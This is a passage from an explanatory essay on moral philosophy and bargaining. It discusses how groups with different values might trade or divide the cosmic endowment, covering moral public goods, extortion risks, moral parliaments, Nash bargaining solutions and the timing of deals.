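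The reply explains why such people might accept a deal, but not why they would consider the result nearly ideal. Someone who cares about large-scale suffering will also care about what happens in everyone else's galaxies. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes people who would be satisfied if their own neighbourhood were the way they wanted it and the rest of the future avoided anything they found repugnant, but the second condition could be very demanding.

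Trade can help when the repugnant thing is a side effect. If a group causes suffering only because a project then takes slightly fewer resources, others can compensate it for using another method. If the group values the suffering itself, it will want much more in return, and there may be no deal.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Linear views can gain far more from trade if their holders share a goal that none of them cares about very much. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who own a galaxy each. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. To each person, a galaxy of the shared good is worth a thousandth of a galaxy used selfishly. If a selfish galaxy is worth 1, the possible outcomes for any one person are:

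| What people do | Value to that person |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses their galaxy selfishly | 1 |
| Only this person switches to the shared good | 0.001 |
| Everyone switches | 1,000 |
| Everyone switches except this person | 1,000.999 |

Acting alone, each person prefers to use their own galaxy selfishly. If all million owners switch, each gets a million galaxies put to a use they value a thousandth as much, which makes them 1,000 times better off. With only two owners, switching would leave each with 0.002 times the value of using their own galaxy selfishly. Switching is worthwhile here only if more than a thousand people do it.

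Forethought calls the shared good a moral public good, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The economist Milton Friedman described the same pattern in 1962, writing that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did.

As the last row of the table shows, each person does slightly better by keeping their own galaxy, whatever the others do. Better technology may not solve this problem and could make it worse. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that someone who expected to have to contribute could alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. If everyone did this, nobody would fund it. Governments today use taxes to deal with free-riders, so Forethought favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for.

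Another possible solution is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains enormous numbers of beings who reason alike, one person's decision to fund the shared good is evidence that the others will fund it too. Under decision theories that count this evidence, nobody can expect to free-ride on those who reason as they do, and even a dictator would have a reason to contribute. MacAskill finds the idea exciting but would not rely on it heavily, because it depends on future people holding particular views about decision theory and cosmology.

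The thousandfold gain also depends on what people want. There is no trade to make if everyone's values have fully converged, or if they have nothing in common. And if people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods, however much those resources achieve, coordination would not increase that spending. Forethought notes that people today behave rather like this, since they rarely give much more after learning that charities are more effective than they thought.

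People also won't necessarily choose the most widely shared good. Suppose a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as one that everyone in the world values. Pooling resources with one billion fellow nationalists is then worth ten times as much to the nationalist as pooling them with all ten billion people. Some groups might even pool their resources to punish wrongdoers excessively, and it would be better if those groups failed to coordinate.

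### Threats, concentrated power and majority bans

Trade needs several parties with something to offer. If only a few people hold power, they may not hold the best moral views, and fewer people can contribute to a moral public good. But spreading power does not guarantee that minorities can trade. A majority could ban something it does not care for, such as an unusual blissful state, even if a minority values it above everything else. A government strong enough to tax free-riders would also be strong enough to enforce such a ban. The outcome also depends on how and when the parties bargain.

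MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion is his biggest worry about a future of widely distributed power and trade. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether he complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. A legal system might prevent extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all sides would agree to one or that it would last.

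If people carry out threats, the damage depends on how a moral view weighs good against bad. The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's assessment for a future in which carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful fraction of all resources.

| How the view counts good and bad | Chance of a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Limit on value, bad subtracted from good first, bad not weighted heavily | Likely |
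| Limit on value, bad subtracted from good first, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely |
| Limit on the value of good, bad counted separately | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best |
| No limit on good, bad not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view combines well with others |
| No limit on good, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely |

If society could prevent such threats, only the linear views would still miss out on a mostly great future through trade.

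Suppose carrying out threats uses 1% of resources and the other 99% go to good ends. On a linear view that weighs good and bad equally, this future scores 98 out of 100. If bad counts 100 times as much, the score is −1, which is worse than extinction. The loss is greatest on views that limit how much good can count but not how much bad can, because once good reaches its limit, each further galaxy can only lower the total.

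## Moral parliaments and bargaining over the size of each share

People need starting shares of the cosmic endowment before they can trade them. At least three things could determine those shares: how likely each moral view is to be right, how many people hold it, and how much power those people have. These can lead to very different divisions. A view with a one in ten chance of being right might have a billion followers or just one, and its followers might control most of the spacecraft or none.

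### A parliament in one person's head

The moral parliament is a model for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory's share of the delegates matches their credence in it, the probability they give to its being right. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does whatever the delegates decide. Bostrom outlined the idea in 2009, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed it in more detail.

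In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She enjoys the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of animals such as pigs also matters, 10% that even clams count, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. If she followed her most probable theory, she would eat the pie, although she is 60% confident that this is wrong. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

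That result depends on the voting rule. Under majority rule, delegates with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose 90 delegates want one plan and 10 want another, and each side scores its own plan at 100 and the other side's at 0. Without a deal, the majority's expected score is 90 and the minority's is 10. A compromise that the majority scores at 95 and the minority at 50 is better for both. Under majority rule, the 90 delegates would have no reason to accept it, because they could pass their own plan and get 100.

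The lottery sometimes picks an option that nearly everyone rejects. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord propose letting the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. This works only if the delegates never find out, which we can simply assume because they are imaginary.

Delegates who represented real groups would soon notice that the lottery was not real. The groups would have to hold a real one, in which a tiny minority could win everything, or find some other reason for the majority to compromise. Credences could no longer set the weights either. One person's 10% credence in a theory reflects that person's own doubt, but a committed utilitarian and a committed environmentalist may each be almost certain of being right, and they have no neutral person whose credences both would accept. Weighting groups by population avoids that problem but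 rewards whoever can copy themselves fastest.

### Choosing one deal from many

Whatever sets the weights, the parties still need a way to choose among the deals that both prefer to no deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a weighted version of a solution by the mathematician John Nash. With two sides, it selects the deal that maximises

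(u₁ − d₁)ᵖ × (u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ

Here *u* is the value of the deal to each side, *d* is the value of the disagreement point, and *p* is the first side's weight, between 0 and 1. A deal is allowed only if it leaves neither side below its disagreement point. Because the formula multiplies the gains, a deal that gives either side no gain scores zero. The formula also works without an exchange rate between the two sides' values, because if one side multiplied all its numbers by ten, every deal's score would rise by the same factor and the best deal would stay the same.

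Suppose first that both sides have linear views, neither values what the other does with its share, and both get nothing if talks fail. If the first side gets a fraction *x* of the endowment, the formula becomes *x*ᵖ(1 − *x*)¹⁻ᵖ, which is greatest when *x* = *p*, so each side's share equals its weight. With a weight of 0.9, the first side gets 90% of the galaxies.

Now suppose the first side is satiable, and its value rises linearly until it has 0.01% of the endowment, then stays constant. If *p* is at least 0.01%, each galaxy given to this side raises the product until it reaches that share. Giving it more only reduces the linear side's value. The satiable side therefore gets exactly 0.01%, whether its weight is 1% or 99%, and the linear side gets the rest.

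This generous result depends on both sides getting nothing if talks fail. Suppose instead that failed talks would lead to a coin toss over who rules, and that the two sides have equal weight. The outcome then depends on what the satiable side would do with the 99.99% it doesn't need. The table gives each side's result as a percentage of its maximum.

| What happens if talks fail | Satiable side's share under the solution | Satiable side's result | Linear side's result |
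|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides get nothing | 0.01% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Coin toss, and the satiable side would waste the remainder | 0.01% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Coin toss, and the satiable side would leave the remainder to the linear side | 0.005% | 50% | 99.995% |
| The linear side is certain to rule | Nothing | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the linear side expects only 50% from the coin toss, so it readily gives up 0.01% to avoid the toss. In the third row, it expects 99.995% from the toss, because it gets almost everything even when it loses. It will therefore give up no more than 0.005%, which is worth exactly as much to the satiable side as the toss, so neither side gains anything from avoiding the toss.

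The satiable side does worse in the third row because, if it won the toss, it would leave whatever it didn't need to the other side. It could get its full share by committing to waste the remainder instead, but that would be a threat. Diminishing returns would help it a little. If its value rose with the square root of its share, it would get about 0.0037% of the endowment and 61% of its maximum value, compared with 50% from the toss.

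### Disagreement points and package deals

Real groups can at least estimate what would happen if talks failed, but moral theories in one person's head cannot actually negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose a disagreement point for them. They consider three main candidates. One gives every theory its worst available result. Another follows a theory picked at random, with probabilities equal to the person's credences. The third is set from outside the bargain, for example by what would happen if the person did nothing. They find no uniquely compelling choice.

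Using the worst result can let an option that nobody wants affect the decision. In one of their examples, Abdullah is choosing a charity project and is torn between a theory that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. The theories score his options as follows:

| Project | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
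| Eradicating a disease that also harms animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he gives the theories equal weight. Without the rat experiments, the worst results are 10 and 0, and the Nash solution selects disease eradication. Adding them changes the worst results to −50 and 0, and the solution switches to cash. Every serious option now scores far above the worst case on the theory that counts animals, so a few extra points on that theory make less difference to the product. To avoid this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst result only from options that no other option beats on both theories.

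Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also find that it matters whether the parties bargain over one decision or several at once. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but cares much more about extinction, while common sense slightly favours helping the homeless but cares much more about not killing. If Jenny treats these as separate decisions, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as a package, the solution is to let the two die and fund work on extinction risk. With their numbers, this package scores 9 on both theories, while two coin tosses score an average of 0 on each.

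A treaty covering all the galaxies at once would therefore probably do better than a separate negotiation over each. But a person can rarely consider every future decision together, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard any smaller set of decisions as arbitrary. This is one reason they tentatively prefer a version of the main rival approach, maximising expected choiceworthiness. Under that approach, a person multiplies each theory's assessment of an option by their credence in the theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. In the version of the paper published in 2023, they take a more balanced view and conclude that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

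### A defence of proportional shares

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends a simpler starting point, in which someone with 60% credence in a theory should first assign it 60% of their resources. Major philanthropists already do something similar. For example, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, divided its money among several "worldviews".

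Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to splitting resources. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If each theory gives the less effective cause a score of 1 per dollar, deworming has an expected score of 3.4 and soup kitchens 2.6, so on this approach every dollar should go to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money 60–40. They also object that the calculation assumes a common scale for measuring value across theories, which may not exist.

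Their approach treats each theory as the owner of its share, which it can use or trade. The disagreement point is the outcome if every theory uses its share independently. They then apply the Nash solution without weights, because credence already determines the size of each share.

Trade is needed because proportional spending can be wasteful. In one case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a programme that leads to more births, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours contraception. If each theory gets half the money, the two programmes cancel out. In the paper's illustration, spending everything on a theory's favourite programme is worth 10 on that theory, spending it on the opposing programme is worth −10, and spending it on malaria nets is worth 3. Splitting the money is therefore worth 0 on both theories and buying nets is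 worth 3, so a bargain between them would fund nets.

In another case, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are starting to flood. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while dividing the bricks between the shafts kills them all. Doing nothing saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. On one theory all the animals matter equally, and on the other a canary matters a quarter as much as a giraffe. Tossing a coin to choose which shaft to block has an expected score of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, while doing nothing scores 18 and 9. (The paper gives 16 and 8 for doing nothing, which looks like a slip but doesn't affect the result.) Literal proportionality would mean dividing the bricks, but the theories' representatives would agree to do nothing.

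Some choices allow neither a split nor a deal. Suppose someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that this is wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery that gives the theory in favor of pushing a 10% chance of deciding, but they disagree among themselves about whether this is plausible. The alternative is to do whatever the lottery would most probably select, which here means not pushing him.

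They also reply to the worry about package size by suggesting that a person's options are all the plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the money together, so she should bargain over both. This rule is sensible for one person, but it makes the result depend on how much the decision-maker can think about at once. A civilisation with superintelligent advisers might be able to consider every galaxy together, and would then reach a different deal from one that could not.

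Proportional shares of the cosmic endowment protect satiable views well but may leave a lot of it unused. A satiable view with 10% credence would get two billion of the 20 billion galaxies, although two million, or 0.01% of the total, would satisfy it. It would be indifferent between keeping the rest and giving it up. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one theory is indifferent between George buying his dream car and giving the money to charity, and they accept either choice. Accepting either choice for galaxies would permit leaving almost two billion of them idle, which is a large loss on a linear view.

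### Shares that follow power

Real groups are unlikely to accept shares based on anyone's credences. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that the terms of a compromise depend on each side's chance of winning if they keep fighting, since fighting is their disagreement point.

He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing with animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them. Each side scores total victory at 100 and defeat at 0. They can do better than fight, because the ecologists care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects. In Tomasik's illustration, if the welfarists get a score of *A*, the ecologists can get up to 100 − *A*²/100. The Nash solution then gives these approximate results:

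| Welfarists' chance of winning | Welfarists' score | Ecologists' score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61 | 63 |
| 20% | 34 | 88 |

In each case, both sides score higher than they could expect to by fighting, but the welfarists' score drops by almost half when their chance of winning falls to 20%.

A group can gain leverage from its ability to make goods that satisfy more than one value system, as well as from its power. Tomasik imagines one group that wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants only staples. Splitting the resources in proportion to power would give the second group a third. But if it can design staples that hold paperclips inside them, it can demand more than a third in return for using the design.

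Some people would rather fight than accept a deal. If someone thinks that a mind twice as large is four times as valuable, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it, so they would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such views are rare.

Many people would object that shares based on power are unfair, because they believe that everyone, however weak, deserves an equal say. Tomasik accepts that his conclusion amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way around it. People can still choose to care about the powerless, but powerless beings such as wild animals will get only what somebody with power wants for them.

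Tomasik is probably right about which deals powerful groups would accept, but their acceptance does not make those deals fair. Power also depends partly on institutions. If an enforceable constitution gave everyone an equal share whenever talks failed, the weak would bargain from a much better position. It would be hard to persuade the strong to sign it, but groups might agree while they are still unsure who will end up strong, which is a reason to bargain early.

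### When to bargain

Distance is another reason to settle the shares early. Tomasik calculates that if representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster met at its centre, each round of talks would take 110 million years, even with messages travelling at the speed of light. He therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide the endowment before the first spacecraft leave, though he doubts that the settlers' values would stay the same for billions of years.

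An early bargain could also turn out badly for one side. In *Is the Potential Astronomical Waste in Our Universe Too Small to Care About?*, Wei Dai (2014) imagines a bet that Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist, could have made when people thought the universe might support unlimited computation. Both gave a 50% chance to a limit of around 10¹²⁰ operations and a 50% chance to a vastly larger one. If the limit was 10¹²⁰, Tom would give Eve everything he owned, $1 million. If it was the larger number, Eve would give Tom $100,000. Tom would accept these terms because money would do so much more good, by his values, in the larger universe. When Dai wrote, the best guess was around 10¹²⁰, so Tom would probably have lost everything he owned.

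Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same bet with votes. Those who care about filling the cosmos with happy lives would give up influence in small universes in exchange for more in enormous ones. We seem to live in a small one, so they would now have little say over what happens to it. Dai hesitates to accept this conclusion because he still seems to care about the resources in our universe, but he finds it hard to say what is wrong with the argument. But if delegates cannot trade, a person may choose an option that is worse than an alternative according to some of their moral theories and better according to none.

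One possible reply is that a person should honour only the deals their delegates would have made with today's evidence. Delegates who already knew the limit would have had no reason to bet on it. This seems reasonable for imaginary delegates, who never made an actual agreement. It is harder to defend for real groups. Eve accepted a real risk of losing $100,000, so Tom cannot fairly cancel the bet just because he lost.

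Timing also affects how much people ask for. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that many people would be easy to satisfy in a bargain today, because they would get most of what they want from goods with steeply diminishing returns. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods, and their remaining preferences might be linear in resources.

An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose someone assigns 100 points to a wonderful life for themselves and their family, which takes 0.01% of the endowment, and one further point to owning all the galaxies, with each galaxy adding equally to that point. They bargain with someone of equal weight whose utility is linear in resources. If both get nothing when talks fail, the Nash solution gives the first person 0.01%. Now suppose they bargain after the first person has become rich enough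 to have the wonderful life anyway. Only the last point is left to bargain over, so the solution gives the first person half of all the galaxies.

An early deal would therefore suit people with linear views, if those who are easy to satisfy would accept it, though they might do better to wait. Tomasik makes a similar point about small movements that expect to grow, comparing them to start-ups deciding whether to sell. Waiting is risky because the growth may never come. The discount company Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 it was worth less than that.
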